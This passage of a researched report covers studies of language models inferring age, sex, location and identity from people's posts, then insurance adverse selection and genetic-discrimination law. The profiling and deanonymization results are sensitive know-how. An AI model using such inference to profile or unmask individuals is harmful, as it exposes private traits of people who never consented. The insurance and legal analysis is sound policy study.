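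Three years later, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported similar accuracy with better labels. Its system turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts and traces each inference back to the posts behind it. It succeeded on 86.7 percent of 700 attributes of 269 invented people. It also succeeded 84.6 percent of the time for 208 real Reddit users, whose age and sex came from tags they had attached to their own accounts. The researchers had first removed comments in which users stated their age or sex directly.

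In the GraphProfiler study, giving the posts directly to the language model, as Staab and colleagues did, was more accurate than GraphProfiler. This scored 88.7 percent on the invented people and 92.1 percent on the real ones, although a few users had written too much for the model to read at once. GraphProfiler's advantage is that it shows which posts reveal the information. It typically based its answer on about 3 percent of a person's posts. A language model given only those posts got about half of the answers right, compared with 7.5 percent when given the same number of random posts.

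The scoring was lenient. An age range counted as correct if it contained the person's age, and a broader region could count in place of a city. Random guessing would also get sex right about half the time. However, every method in the study ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models can probably do better with the same posts.

Models can also work out who wrote anonymous posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used models to identify 67 percent of 338 Hacker News users from profiles stripped of names and links, though these users had once published their identities and were easier to find than most. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a person's approximate ratings of two films and the approximate dates of those ratings. The agent picked that person's record out of 1,000 anonymous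 ones 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an older method built for the purpose.

### Which estimates hold for a person

A model's inferences about an individual are most reliable when the data contain a direct trace of the trait. Diabetic damage is visible in a photograph of the retina, and people who post online for years usually reveal their sex, rough age or home town at some point. Inferring race from chest X-rays is nearly as reliable, but the ultrasound results are a reason to distrust such inferences at any hospital where nobody has tested the model.

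Estimates from steps, sleep, voices and medical records are mostly reliable only for groups. A health service can use them to predict how many cases to expect, and an insurer can use them to set prices for thousands of customers. For one person, they are a reason to do a proper test, though a weaker one when the disease is rare. Predictions that someone will develop a disease deserve more caution than estimates of whether they already have it.

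The text studies provide the least evidence about the requests that cause the most concern, such as when a user pastes in a colleague's posts and asks what is wrong with her. None of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues or Khan and colleagues tested is a health trait. Staab and colleagues mention that a snoop could infer mental health, but they didn't measure how accurately a model would do so.

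Their scores can't be assumed to hold for illness. Everyone has an age and a birthplace, so a model that names one has a fair chance of being right, but most people don't have any given disease. A model that always answered "no emphysema" would be right for about 99 percent of the survey participants and would never find a case, while one that readily suggested illnesses would mostly suggest them for healthy people. A useful test would need to include many healthy writers and count the false alarms.

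A test of accuracy would also need medical records. Both a reader and a model can easily infer diabetes from a post about a broken insulin pump. But if a woman writes only that she is always tired, neither can tell whether she has diabetes, depression or a new baby. Labels based only on reading posts would leave out people like her, about whom a chatbot is most likely to guess wrong.

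## What happens to an insurance market when predictions are withheld

Withholding an AI model's health predictions from insurers protects the people it would have flagged as likely to fall ill. Insurers reply that everybody else then pays more, and that some kinds of insurance might disappear. *Don't ask, don't tell*, a note from Swiss Re, warns of unexpected losses if people at high genetic risk buy a lot of cover while people at low risk stay away. Swiss Re insures other insurers, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but the mechanism is real. The harm depends on how many customers know something about their risk that their insurer doesn't, and on whether they act on it.

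### A pool of 100 people

Imagine 100 people who could each lose $100,000 next year. Ninety of them have a 1 percent chance of the loss, and the other ten have a 10 percent chance. If an insurer with no running costs could tell them apart, it would charge the low-risk people $1,000 each and the high-risk people $10,000 each. If it can't tell them apart, or the law forbids it to try, it has to charge a single price. It expects to pay out $90,000 to the low-risk group and $100,000 to the high-risk group, so each person's premium is $1,900.

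That premium is a bargain for the ten high-risk customers, but it is almost twice the expected cost of the 90 low-risk ones. Some of the 90 will pay it anyway because they fear the loss. Suppose half of the 90 leave. The insurer now has 55 customers and expects to pay out $145,000, so it has to raise the premium to $2,636. More low-risk customers may then leave. If only 20 of them stayed, the premium would be $4,000, and if they all left, it would be $10,000.

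In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse. In insurance, the customers have the private knowledge. Economists call the extreme case a death spiral, but it isn't inevitable. If the 45 low-risk people who stayed would each pay up to $3,000 for peace of mind, the premium settles at $2,636 and nobody else leaves.

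The share of high-risk people also matters a great deal. If one person in 100 had the 10 percent risk, the pooled premium would be $1,090. If one in 1,000 did, it would be $1,009, and few people would cancel a policy over an extra $9.

### Using limited cover to sort customers

Insurers compete on how much cover they offer as well as on price. In 1976 the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed how this could separate high-risk from low-risk customers without predicting anyone's risk. An insurer offers full cover for $10,000 alongside a limited policy at the low-risk rate of one cent per dollar of cover. High-risk people choose full cover because they are more likely to need it, and low-risk people choose the limited policy.

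The low-risk people suffer from this arrangement. They can't buy full cover at a fair price, because a cheap policy that generous would attract the high-risk people too. To see how tight the limit can be, suppose everyone has $120,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution in which each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. High-risk people are indifferent between the two policies when

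$$0.9\ln(120-0.01x)+0.1\ln(20+0.99x)=\ln(110)$$

where $x$ is the amount of limited cover in thousands of dollars. The left side is their expected utility with the limited policy, and the right side is their utility with full cover. The solution is about 32, so low-risk people could insure only about $32,000 of a $100,000 loss.

In a review of the actuary Guy Thomas's book on adverse selection, Hoy (*Book Review*, 2018) complains that economists often misuse this model. It predicts limited cover only when high-risk people make up a large enough share of the population. When they are rarer, the model has no stable outcome, so it can't predict what insurers will do. Hoy thinks it clearly doesn't apply to a ban on using genetic test results in health or long-term care insurance.

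Hoy prefers a model that Charles Wilson published in 1977, in which insurers think further ahead. Suppose a rival draws low-risk customers away from a policy that everyone shares. The shared policy then loses money, so its insurer withdraws it. The high-risk customers move to the rival, whose cheap policy may lose money too. A rival that foresees this won't make the offer, so the shared policy can survive.

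Thomas doubts that insurers sort customers by offering limited cover. He notes that the deductibles in car insurance, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves, are far too small to separate risky drivers from safe ones. Hoy agrees about cars, but notes that standard American health plans cover from 60 to 90 percent of expected costs. That range could allow a good deal of sorting, though he knows of no definitive evidence that healthier people choose the plans that cover less.

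### Counting losses instead of customers

A pool that shrinks from 100 people to 55 looks like a failure. In Thomas (2017), in *Insurance and adverse selection*, the measure of success is instead "loss coverage", the share of a population's expected losses that insurance would pay:

$$\text{loss coverage}=\frac{\text{expected losses of the people who buy}}{\text{expected losses of the whole population}}$$

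The imaginary population has 1.9 expected losses a year, 0.9 in the low-risk group and 1.0 in the high-risk group. The 55 people who buy insurance at $2,636 account for 1.45 of those expected losses, so loss coverage is 76 percent.

Now suppose the insurer is allowed to charge by risk. Eighty low-risk people buy at $1,000, but only four of the high-risk people buy at $10,000. The insurer has 84 customers with 1.2 expected losses between them, so loss coverage is 63 percent. Under risk pricing, the insurer covers more people but fewer of the losses.

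| Pricing | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Premium | Loss coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, everyone buys | 90 | 10 | $1,900 | 100% |
| One price, half the low risks leave | 45 | 10 | $2,636 | 76% |
| Prices by risk | 80 | 4 | $1,000 or $10,000 | 63% |
| One price, all the low risks leave | 0 | 4 | $10,000 | 21% |

As the last row shows, a single price covers more losses than risk pricing only if adverse selection stays moderate. If all ten high-risk people buy, it does so as long as more than 20 of the low-risk people stay. Thomas stresses the same limit. In his example of ten people, loss coverage rises from 50 to 56 percent as the number of buyers falls from five to three, but it would drop to 25 percent if only one high-risk buyer were left.

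The University of Kent paper *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* defends loss coverage partly because governments can measure it. Economists would rather maximize expected utility, which they can't observe directly and have to estimate from purchases that people often make carelessly. That is a fair practical point, but loss coverage doesn't account for what people pay. In the second row, 45 low-risk people each pay $1,636 more than their expected cost, and 35 others who would have bought at $1,000 have no insurance. Loss coverage can show that adverse selection doesn't always make insurance do less of its job, but not whether the population is better off.

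Hoy accepts Thomas's measure. The losses covered can rise under a ban when high-risk people are few or their risk isn't much above average. Hoy thinks a ban on genetic information in life insurance probably meets these conditions, because only a small fraction of people have a genetic result that greatly changes their chance of dying early.

### How knowledge can destroy insurance

Suppose instead that none of the 100 people knows their own risk. As far as anyone can tell, each has a 1.9 percent chance of the loss, so $1,900 is a fair price for each. Before they buy, a test reveals everyone's group to them and to the insurer. The insurer now charges 90 of them $1,000 and the other ten $10,000.

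If a test shows that someone is certain to lose $100,000, the fair premium is $100,000 and there is nothing left to insure. Testing everyone leaves total losses the same, but people can no longer insure against turning out to be one of those who will have the loss. If the test did nothing to prevent the loss, cautious people would have voted against it beforehand. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who analyzed how information can destroy opportunities to share risk. The danger of being placed in a class with high premiums is also called classification risk, a term that *Classification risk in health insurance* (Holzapfel, 2023) applies to genetic and behavioral data.

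People can protect themselves by buying insurance before they take a genetic test. *How are genetic test results being used by Australian life insurers?* describes people who do this with guaranteed-renewable policies, so that a bad result can't count against them. In *Genetic discrimination by Australian insurance companies*, very few respondents had obtained life insurance at standard rates after a positive result, and many had bought some before it. *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia* reports that other people still decline tests because they fear discrimination by insurers, even when doctors could help prevent the condition.

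AI inference makes it harder to buy insurance before learning about a health risk. People choose when to take a genetic test, but a chatbot might tell a woman what her step counts suggest about her health before she has thought about life insurance, and she may then have to declare it when she applies. She therefore has a financial as well as a personal reason to want a say in when she hears it.

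Keeping predictions from insurers avoids the Hirshleifer effect, because the ten high-risk people can still buy at the pooled price. But if those ten know their own risk, they have the private knowledge that causes adverse selection. A government has to judge which problem is worse, and that depends on how much more buyers know about their risk than insurers do.

### Tests for single genes

Actuaries began measuring the gap with rare disorders caused by a single gene. *The Impact of Genetic Information on the Insurance Industry* (Macdonald and Yu, 2011) combined models of six of these disorders, including Huntington's disease, early-onset Alzheimer's and inherited breast cancer. The models follow members of affected families as they learn their family history, decide whether to take a test, buy insurance, and fall ill or die. The cost of adverse selection is the rise in everyone's premiums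 needed to pay for the extra claims.

*Inherited Heart Disorders and Implications for Life Insurance and Health Insurance* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2018) reports that withholding test results from insurers nearly always cost less than 1 percent of premiums. In the worst case for life insurance, people with bad results bought policies at a rate of 25 percent a year and few other people bought them. Premiums for women then rose by 0.6 percent if insurers could still ask about family history and by 2 percent if they couldn't. For critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease, the corresponding figures were 1.2 and 2.9 percent.

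Another actuary, Bob Howard, a former president of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, expected a much worse result. In the institute's *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014), he estimated that a ban on using genetic tests could raise term life insurance premiums by 30 percent for men and 50 percent for women.

Much of the disagreement comes from Howard's assumptions. He assumed that 75 percent of people with a positive result would buy $1 million of life insurance, and he did not account for family history. He also included 13 disorders. In one part of his model, four inherited heart conditions account for about three quarters of the cost, and Huntington's disease accounts for less than 1 percent.

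Haçarız and colleagues found reasons to think such estimates exaggerate the danger from heart conditions. Many studies of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, count resuscitated patients as "sudden cardiac deaths". Leaving out those patients and other non-fatal cases cuts the annual death rate between ages 30 and 59 from 0.9 to 0.56 percent. Carriers can also exploit a test only if they have no symptoms or family history that they must disclose. Most people who take the test have a family history, because doctors usually offer it after a relative has fallen ill.

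Howard's million-dollar policies reflect a fear of speculation. Macdonald (2024), in *Genetic testing and actuarial science*, distinguishes people who buy enough insurance to protect their families from people who buy as much as they can as a bet on an early death. *Will Genetic Test Results Be Monetized in Life Insurance?* examines whether carriers would make such bets, perhaps with an investor's money, and finds the idea unconvincing, partly because even carriers with high death rates often live for decades. At an extra death rate of 1 percent a year, about 74 percent of carriers would not die of the disease within 30 years, and someone would have to pay the premiums all that time.

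The evidence so far supports the lower estimates of harm. *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban*, written for Canada's privacy commissioner, reports no apparent significant harm in European countries that kept genetic results from life insurers. Thomas's review of the evidence in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification* suggests that adverse selection is often hard to find in practice. But these results come from a time when few people had taken a test, and the tests mostly detected rare disorders. The invented pool behaves the same way when only one person in 1,000 has a high risk.

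### Polygenic indexes

Single-gene tests matter to a few families, but a polygenic index for a common disease gives everyone a score, so it can give the whole population private knowledge of their risk. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, revised May 2026) estimates what would happen if customers knew their scores and insurers couldn't use them.

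One study examined critical illness insurance using genetic data and medical records from UK Biobank. In its model, people buy a policy at 35 that lasts until they are 65. Insurers know each buyer's family history, weight, smoking, blood pressure and other non-genetic facts. The insurers put everyone whose estimated risk is within 25 percent of the average into a standard class and charge them all the same price. The study then measured how much risk varies within that class once customers also know their polygenic indexes.

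They did this for current indexes and for two versions of future ones. In the cautious version, an index captures only the genetic influence that scientists can already attribute to a set of measured variants. In the other, it captures the full genetic influence that researchers infer by comparing identical and fraternal twins. For prostate cancer, the current index explains 9.9 percent of the variation in men's underlying risk, and the future ones would explain 18 and 57 percent.

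#### The implicit tax

To measure adverse selection, Azevedo and colleagues use the "implicit tax", which the economist Nathaniel Hendren introduced in 2013. Suppose a customer has to share a pool with everyone whose risk is at least as high as her own. The implicit tax is how much more she would pay than a fair price for her own risk, as a percentage of that fair price. If her risk is $r$ and the average risk in the pool is $\bar r$, it is

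$$t(r)=\frac{\bar r/(1-\bar r)}{r/(1-r)}-1$$

For a low-risk person in the pool of 100, $r$ is 0.01 and $\bar r$ is 0.019, so the implicit tax is 92 percent. The formula uses odds because it describes a customer who pays the premium only if the loss doesn't happen.

The researchers report the lowest implicit tax at any point up to the 80th percentile of risk. By this measure, Hendren found taxes of 7 to 35 percent in parts of insurance markets that were working and 43 to 83 percent in parts that insurers had stopped serving.

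| Critical illness policy | Non-genetic facts only | Current indexes | Future indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87–427% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65–134% |
| Several diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54–244% |
| Several diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46–146% |

With the cautious version of the future index, a man at the 5th percentile of the standard class would have a 0.4 percent chance of prostate cancer by 65, and a man at the 95th percentile would have a 16.5 percent chance. Since both would pay the same premium, the first would have little reason to buy a policy for prostate cancer alone, and the second would have a strong reason to buy one.

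The rows for several diseases are closer to what insurers sell, since a typical policy covers 20 to 50 conditions. Someone with a bad score for one disease often has an ordinary score for the others, so overall risk varies less between people. Both figures are within Hendren's range for working markets with current indexes, but above it with future ones, even on the cautious assumption.

Azevedo and colleagues also simulated a market for insurance against heart conditions, using American data on health and willingness to take risks. They set up the model so that 30 percent of people bought insurance when nobody knew their polygenic index. When everyone knew their current index, 21 percent bought it. With either version of the future index, nobody did.

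#### What the estimates assume

The main results assume that every customer knows their polygenic index and combines it sensibly with what else they know about their health. If only 10 percent of people learned their index, there would be little adverse selection, even with future indexes. If half did, the implicit tax on policies for several diseases would be just below Hendren's range for failed markets under the cautious assumption and within that range under the other.

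The sample included only people of European ancestry, because good indexes for other populations are not yet readily available. Customers of other ancestries would therefore learn less from current indexes, and the figures may be too high for a mixed population. The model also leaves out people who cancel their policies early, and it assumes insurers don't get better at predicting disease from non-genetic data. If they did, customers would have less private knowledge. Azevedo and colleagues doubt this will happen quickly, because most biological markers reveal a disease that has already begun rather than one that is decades away.

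Macdonald is less worried, arguing that polygenic risks vary about as much as other medical risks underwriters already handle. He sees no reason why insurers couldn't cope. But underwriters handle those other risks by asking about them. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if insurers ignored even the non-genetic facts and charged everyone the same, the implicit tax on a policy for several diseases would be 69 percent for men and 65 percent for women. Hiding smoking, weight and family history from insurers would therefore do more damage than hiding today's polygenic indexes. Similarly, in Holzapfel's theoretical model, banning behavioral data in health insurance worsens adverse selection on genetic differences.

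The danger also varies by type of insurance. Genes explain only about a quarter of the variation in how long adults live, and existing genetic scores for lifespan are weak. *Genetic risk scores in life insurance underwriting* still found that a set of scores could identify people whose median lifespan was 2.6 years shorter. Both life insurers and their customers could use that difference, but it is much smaller than the differences in disease risk that threaten critical illness insurance.

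### Whether people act on what they learn

All these models assume that people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance. The best evidence comes from long-term care insurance in the United States. In *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2009), Oster, Shoulson and colleagues studied about 1,000 people who each had a close relative, usually a parent, with Huntington's disease. Carriers typically fall ill between 30 and 50 and need care for many years. The researchers calculated that a known carrier could therefore expect almost $4 back for each dollar of premium, compared with 82 cents for a typical customer.

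About 10 percent of the general population owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25 percent of people at risk of Huntington's and nearly 50 percent of those who had learned they carried the mutation. Known carriers were 30 percentage points more likely to own it than people from similar families who had tested negative. This is the most convincing comparison, because children inherit the mutation by chance. Ownership among carriers rose mainly after the test. However, only 91 people took a test during the study, and the researchers had to infer the results from later symptoms or from people's own statements about their risk, which they could do for 67 of them.

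The carriers of the Huntington's mutation did nothing dishonest. The application forms that Oster and colleagues reviewed asked whether applicants had the disease, but not about their genetic risk or family history.

People respond to less certain news too. APOE4, a variant of the APOE gene that about 15 percent of people carry, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but doesn't make it inevitable. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's Disease And Its Impact On Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick, Mathews and colleagues, 2005) describes a randomized trial in which some adult children of Alzheimer's patients learned whether they carried APOE4. Over the next year, almost 17 percent of those who learned they were carriers changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 2 percent of those who tested negative and 4 percent of those who received no result.

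With only 48 carriers, that 17 percent is about eight people, and Zick and colleagues call the finding suggestive. They found no significant change in health, life or disability insurance. *Genetic Testing For Alzheimer's And Long-Term Care Insurance* (Taylor, Cook-Deegan and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result from a second trial, in which 23.7 percent of APOE4 carriers had changed their long-term care insurance or planned to, compared with 8.7 percent of people with the most common version of the gene.

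The participants had all seen a parent or sibling develop Alzheimer's, so other people might react less strongly. Carriers also cost insurers less than their reaction might suggest. In a separate survey of older people in North Carolina, Taylor and colleagues estimated that 12.7 percent of carriers entered a nursing home, compared with 10.1 percent of people with the common version of the gene. If many APOE4 carriers bought insurance, an insurer's costs would rise, but by much less than if the same number of Huntington's carriers did.

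Oster and colleagues also estimated how many customers like the Huntington's carriers a market could bear. In their model, a single insurer sells to people who know they will need care and to people with no special knowledge. Once the first group reaches about 3 percent of the population, the insurer makes more money by selling only to that group. They estimated the actual share would be around 0.1 percent, even if everyone eligible for a relevant genetic test took one. Many more people carry APOE4, but they can't be certain they will need care, so the 3 percent figure doesn't apply to them.

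### A model that answers customers but not insurers

Taylor and colleagues consider four cases, depending on whether customers, insurers, both or neither know an APOE result. An AI developer chooses among similar cases when it decides whom its model will answer. If the model refuses everyone, neither side learns anything from it. If it answers everyone, high-risk people pay more or lose cover. If it answers only insurers, people could face high premiums they don't understand, and Taylor and colleagues expect some of them to decline insurance they need.

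The remaining policy is for models to answer customers and refuse insurers. This policy follows naturally from restricting how inferences are used, but it also recreates the information gap that Azevedo and colleagues measured.

The gap matters only to the extent that the woman learns something from the model that her insurer doesn't already know. In the UK Biobank data, the current index for coronary artery disease adds one percentage point to the variation in risk that non-genetic facts explain, and the implicit tax is 18 percent. The index for prostate cancer adds eight points, and the tax is 60 percent. Much of what step counts reveal about diabetes may come from age and fitness, and an insurer can ask for a blood test to learn more. An estimate from step counts should therefore cause little adverse selection. A forecast from DNA is a bigger problem because no ordinary medical examination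 would reveal the same thing decades ahead.

Azevedo and colleagues assume that everyone knows their scores, and chatbots could also make that assumption more realistic. Tens of millions of people have bought home genetic tests, mostly to explore their ancestry. Taylor and colleagues noted in 2010 that customers of such companies could, with some effort, work out their APOE status using free websites. A model that reads and explains a customer's genetic data file would remove most of that work. It could help raise the share of people who know their genetic risks from 10 percent, where Azevedo and colleagues found little adverse selection, toward 50 percent, where they found a good deal.

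A man who learns that his risk of prostate cancer is close to zero may cancel his policy, leaving the other customers to pay more. A developer that wanted to protect the insurance pool would therefore have to withhold reassuring estimates as well as worrying ones.

But people who learn about a risk may act to reduce it. *Assessing the Impact of Developments in Genetic Testing on Insurers' Risk Exposure* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Parkinson and colleagues, 2022) points out that this could lower insurers' costs. If the woman with the fitness tracker has a blood test and starts treatment for diabetes, she is less likely to have the stroke that her critical illness policy covers. Azevedo and colleagues' estimates don't include these savings, which are probably larger for diabetes than for diseases that nobody can prevent.

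A risk to the insurance pool is a poor reason to refuse the woman an estimate about herself. She would lose a chance at early treatment to keep other people's premiums slightly lower, and she could still get a genetic forecast from a testing company. Changing how insurance works would be a better response to that risk.

### Remedies

Compulsory insurance solves both problems. If all 100 people in the imaginary pool must buy, the premium stays at $1,900, insurance covers every loss, and nobody becomes uninsurable by learning their risk. The 90 low-risk people each pay $900 more than their expected cost, and some of them would rather not buy at all. Conley considers such a mandate for long-term care, which most older people eventually need, and so do Taylor and colleagues. A mandate would be harder to justify for critical illness insurance, which many people are content to go without.

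Group insurance helps keep low-risk people in the pool without a law, because people who get cover through a job or pension fund mostly have it for reasons other than their health. In 2015, about 14 million of Australia's 21.9 million active life insurance policies were group policies within pension funds.

Limits on the sum insured, like Britain's, curb speculation. If the ten high-risk people in the pool each bought $1 million of cover while the others bought $100,000, the pooled price per $100,000 would rise from $1,900 to $5,737. If insurers could use predictions for any cover above $100,000, the price of the basic policy would stay at $1,900. Insurers can also set lower limits where adverse selection is more likely. Under limits that Australian insurers introduced in 2019, people could keep an adverse genetic result private for up to 500,000 Australian dollars of death cover, but only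 200,000 of trauma cover, a form of critical illness insurance, according to slides from ASNY (2019), an actuaries' society in New York.

These limits work better for rare mutations than for polygenic indexes. They stop a few carriers from buying very large policies, but they don't stop thousands of people with slightly bad scores from buying ordinary ones, or people with good scores from leaving the market.

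Insurers can also design policies that are less exposed to adverse selection. Some keep life insurance premiums low by counting on many customers to cancel before they die, but people who know they are at high risk are less likely to cancel. *Lapse-Supported Life Insurance and Adverse Selection* (Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald, 2024) shows that this pricing magnifies the cost of adverse selection. One of the paper's solutions is to design policies that make no profit from cancellations.

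For critical illness insurance, Azevedo and colleagues suggest that governments look at how they regulate other markets with the same problem. A government can provide the insurance itself, or it can set up managed competition, in which private insurers compete under rules that limit how they select and price customers, often with payments to insurers that attract expensive ones. They warn that banning the use of genetic information could sometimes leave everyone worse off than an alternative policy would. Oster and colleagues' model shows how this can happen. While high-risk people are rare, they gain from a ban and everyone else can still buy insurance. Once the insurer sells only to high-risk people, those people pay the full high-risk price even with the ban, so letting the insurer see genetic results would cost them nothing and would allow everyone else to buy insurance again.

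## What the law says about inferred health and genetic traits

Most laws on genetic discrimination assume that people learn about someone's genes by testing a sample in a laboratory. An AI model can estimate a person's health risks without a sample, so her legal protection may depend on how the law defines a genetic test. A model might estimate that the woman with the fitness tracker has diabetes, that she will develop it within ten years, or that she carries a gene that makes it more likely. European law treats these three estimates much alike, but American law distinguishes between them.

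### The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

The main American law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information and limits their collection of it. The federal employment rules, in eCFR's *Definitions specific to GINA*, define genetic information mainly by where it comes from. It includes the results of genetic tests on a person or their relatives, illnesses in the family, and the fact that someone has sought a genetic service such as counseling.

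A genetic test is an analysis of human DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites (small molecules the body produces) that detects "genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes". BRCA tests and DNA tests for ancestry are genetic tests, but a cholesterol test is not.

Step counts aren't on that list. If an employer's model guessed from the woman's steps that she carried a harmful gene variant, the guess would not be information about a genetic test, because no one was tested. Read literally, GINA would let the employer act on the guess but not on a laboratory report of the same variant. A court might read the law more broadly because of its purpose, but there is little in the wording to support that.

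GINA can cover an inference made without a test mainly through family history, which includes illness in relatives up to the fourth degree, such as a first cousin's children. If a chatbot reads an employee's posts about caring for her father and concludes that he has Huntington's disease, her employer may not use that conclusion against her, because it is information about a relative's illness. GINA's rules excuse employers who come across such information in newspapers or on public websites, but not those who went looking for it.

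GINA's definition of genetic information excludes race and ethnicity unless the information comes from a genetic test. The law therefore covers ancestry that an employer learns from a DNA report but not ancestry that a model infers from a photograph. This exclusion matters less because federal civil rights law forbids racial discrimination at work however the employer learned an employee's race.

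Many predictions combine genetic and other data. *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination* (Park, Baruch and Cohen, 2026) argues that GINA covers a polygenic index even if the calculation includes some non-genetic facts, such as age. Otherwise an employer could escape the law by adding an employee's age to the formula. The argument is convincing when the other facts are minor. It is harder to apply to a model that combines one gene variant with years of medical records and step counts, because the variant may hardly affect the result.

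### The gap between GINA and disability law

GINA does not protect people against discrimination over a disease that has "manifested", meaning one that a suitably trained professional has diagnosed or could reasonably diagnose. A disease doesn't count as manifested if the diagnosis is based principally on genetic information. An estimate that the woman has diabetes now therefore falls outside GINA, both because it concerns a present illness and because it doesn't come from a genetic source.

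The Americans with Disabilities Act may protect her instead. It covers people who have a disability and people whom an employer "regards as" having one. If her employer passes her over because a model flagged her as diabetic, she could have a claim even if the model was wrong. She would still need to find out about the estimate and prove that it influenced the decision.

The ADA may not protect someone from an employer who acts on an estimate that she will develop diabetes in ten years. Park and colleagues report that several federal appeals courts have held that the ADA does not apply when an employer acts on a belief about a future condition. In one of these cases, *Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe*, a railway refused to hire a man because it thought his weight put him at risk of sleep apnea, diabetes and heart disease. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the railway in 2019. The company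 had inferred future illness from his weight, much as a model does from step counts.

Under these rulings, employers may act on a health forecast from ordinary data, but GINA would have forbidden the railway to reject the man if it had based the same forecast on his DNA. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a predisposition to disease can itself be a disability. In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), it ruled that a woman with HIV but no symptoms could be disabled because the infection affected her ability to have children. The dissent warned that this reasoning, taken to its limit, would count everyone with a genetic marker for a serious disease as already disabled.

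Park and colleagues also show that workers can be protected from being fired without being entitled to help at work. They imagine Barry, a construction worker with no symptoms whose polygenic index shows a high risk of heart disease. He asks for less stressful tasks. GINA doesn't require employers to adjust anyone's job, and the ADA doesn't require it for people who are only regarded as disabled. A model could therefore warn an employee to avoid certain work, but the warning wouldn't give her any right to avoid it.

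### Life, disability and long-term care insurance in the United States

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, American insurers selling health coverage to individuals and small employers may vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. They may not set prices using a health estimate based on step counts, whether or not that estimate counts as genetic information under GINA.

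GINA doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. States regulate these types of insurance, and UI Libraries' *US State Laws Regulating Genetic Discrimination in Insurance* maps their widely varying rules as of October 2024. Florida has the best-known ban. Since 2020, life and long-term care insurers there may not deny coverage or charge different premiums because of genetic information.

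#### California

California's AB 1798 covers life and disability insurance, including policies that replace lost income. It excludes health insurance and doesn't mention long-term care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and under the state's usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The law, reproduced in *AB 1798* on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026), defines genetic information as information derived from genetic testing, and a genetic test as a laboratory test that scientists and doctors generally accept. It expressly excludes questions about family history, and it also excludes routine examinations and blood or urine analysis unless they are done specifically to obtain genetic information. An AI estimate is not a laboratory test, so a life insurer could still base a premium on step counts or an AI model's analysis of an applicant's posts.

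Insurers may use a genetic result only to rule out an adverse finding in the applicant's medical record. The result must already be in that record and must not come from a home testing kit. The insurer also needs the applicant's written consent, unless the applicant supplied the result. A woman whose record mentions a family history of breast cancer could use a negative result to show that she didn't inherit the mutation.

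Insurers may also consider any present disease, even one diagnosed from a genetic test. Under GINA, by contrast, a disease has not manifested if the diagnosis rests principally on genetic information. Someone with a genetic diagnosis and no symptoms could therefore be protected from her employer but not from her life insurer.

An older California rule handles inferred ancestry much better. Life and disability insurers may not treat race, national origin or ancestry in itself as a reason to charge a higher premium. The rule isn't limited to any source of information, so it covers a guess from a photograph as well as a DNA result. According to an analysis for the Assembly's insurance committee, whether to ban the use of genetic information depends on whether it is seen as more like race or more like medical history. The legislature chose a ban, but one that applies only to information from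 a particular kind of test.

#### Illinois

Illinois widened its definition beyond genes with SB 2886, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*, the Alzheimer's Impact Movement welcomes the law as protection for people who take the new blood tests for signs of the disease. These tests measure proteins, so a law that covers only genetic information might not cover them.

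The change covers much more than Alzheimer's. According to Inside Privacy's *Illinois expands genetic privacy law to biomarkers*, biomarker testing means analyzing a patient's tissue, blood or fluid for any measured sign of a biological process, a disease or a response to treatment. People can sue and recover $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

Inferences from posts or step counts involve no sample, so they are not biomarker testing, but they might still count as biomarkers. The law defines a biomarker as an objectively measured characteristic evaluated as an indicator of biological processes, and that definition doesn't mention a sample. The version of Illinois General Assembly's *SB2886* that the state Senate passed forbids employers to request or act on "biomarkers" as well as biomarker tests. A lawyer could argue that step counts become a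 biomarker once an employer uses them to look for diabetes, though a judge might reply that the legislature was thinking of blood tests.

The Illinois law applies to employers and to accident and health insurance, but the Senate's version exempts long-term care insurers from its underwriting ban. A woman with a positive Alzheimer's blood test would be protected at work but could have trouble buying long-term care insurance. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799* (2026), would remove that exemption and extend the rules to life and disability insurers. It was awaiting a second reading in the Senate in February 2026.

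An April 2026 draft of California's AB 1798 would also have stopped life and disability insurers from using biomarker results, but the final law doesn't mention biomarkers. It restricts how life insurers use genetic data, while Illinois restricts how employers and health insurers use data on genes and blood proteins. Neither law clearly stops a life insurer from using an illness that a model infers from step counts.

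### Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 applies to anyone who provides goods or services or enters into contracts, so it covers every type of insurance. Nobody may require a person to take a genetic test or disclose the result. A company also needs written consent to collect or use the result. Offenders can go to prison for up to five years.

The Act applies to a broad range of parties, but its protection is narrow. It defines a genetic test as only the analysis of DNA, RNA or chromosomes, for purposes such as predicting a disease or the chance of passing it on. An insurer that estimates the same risk from a customer's step counts is therefore not using a genetic test. Insurers may also still ask about family history.

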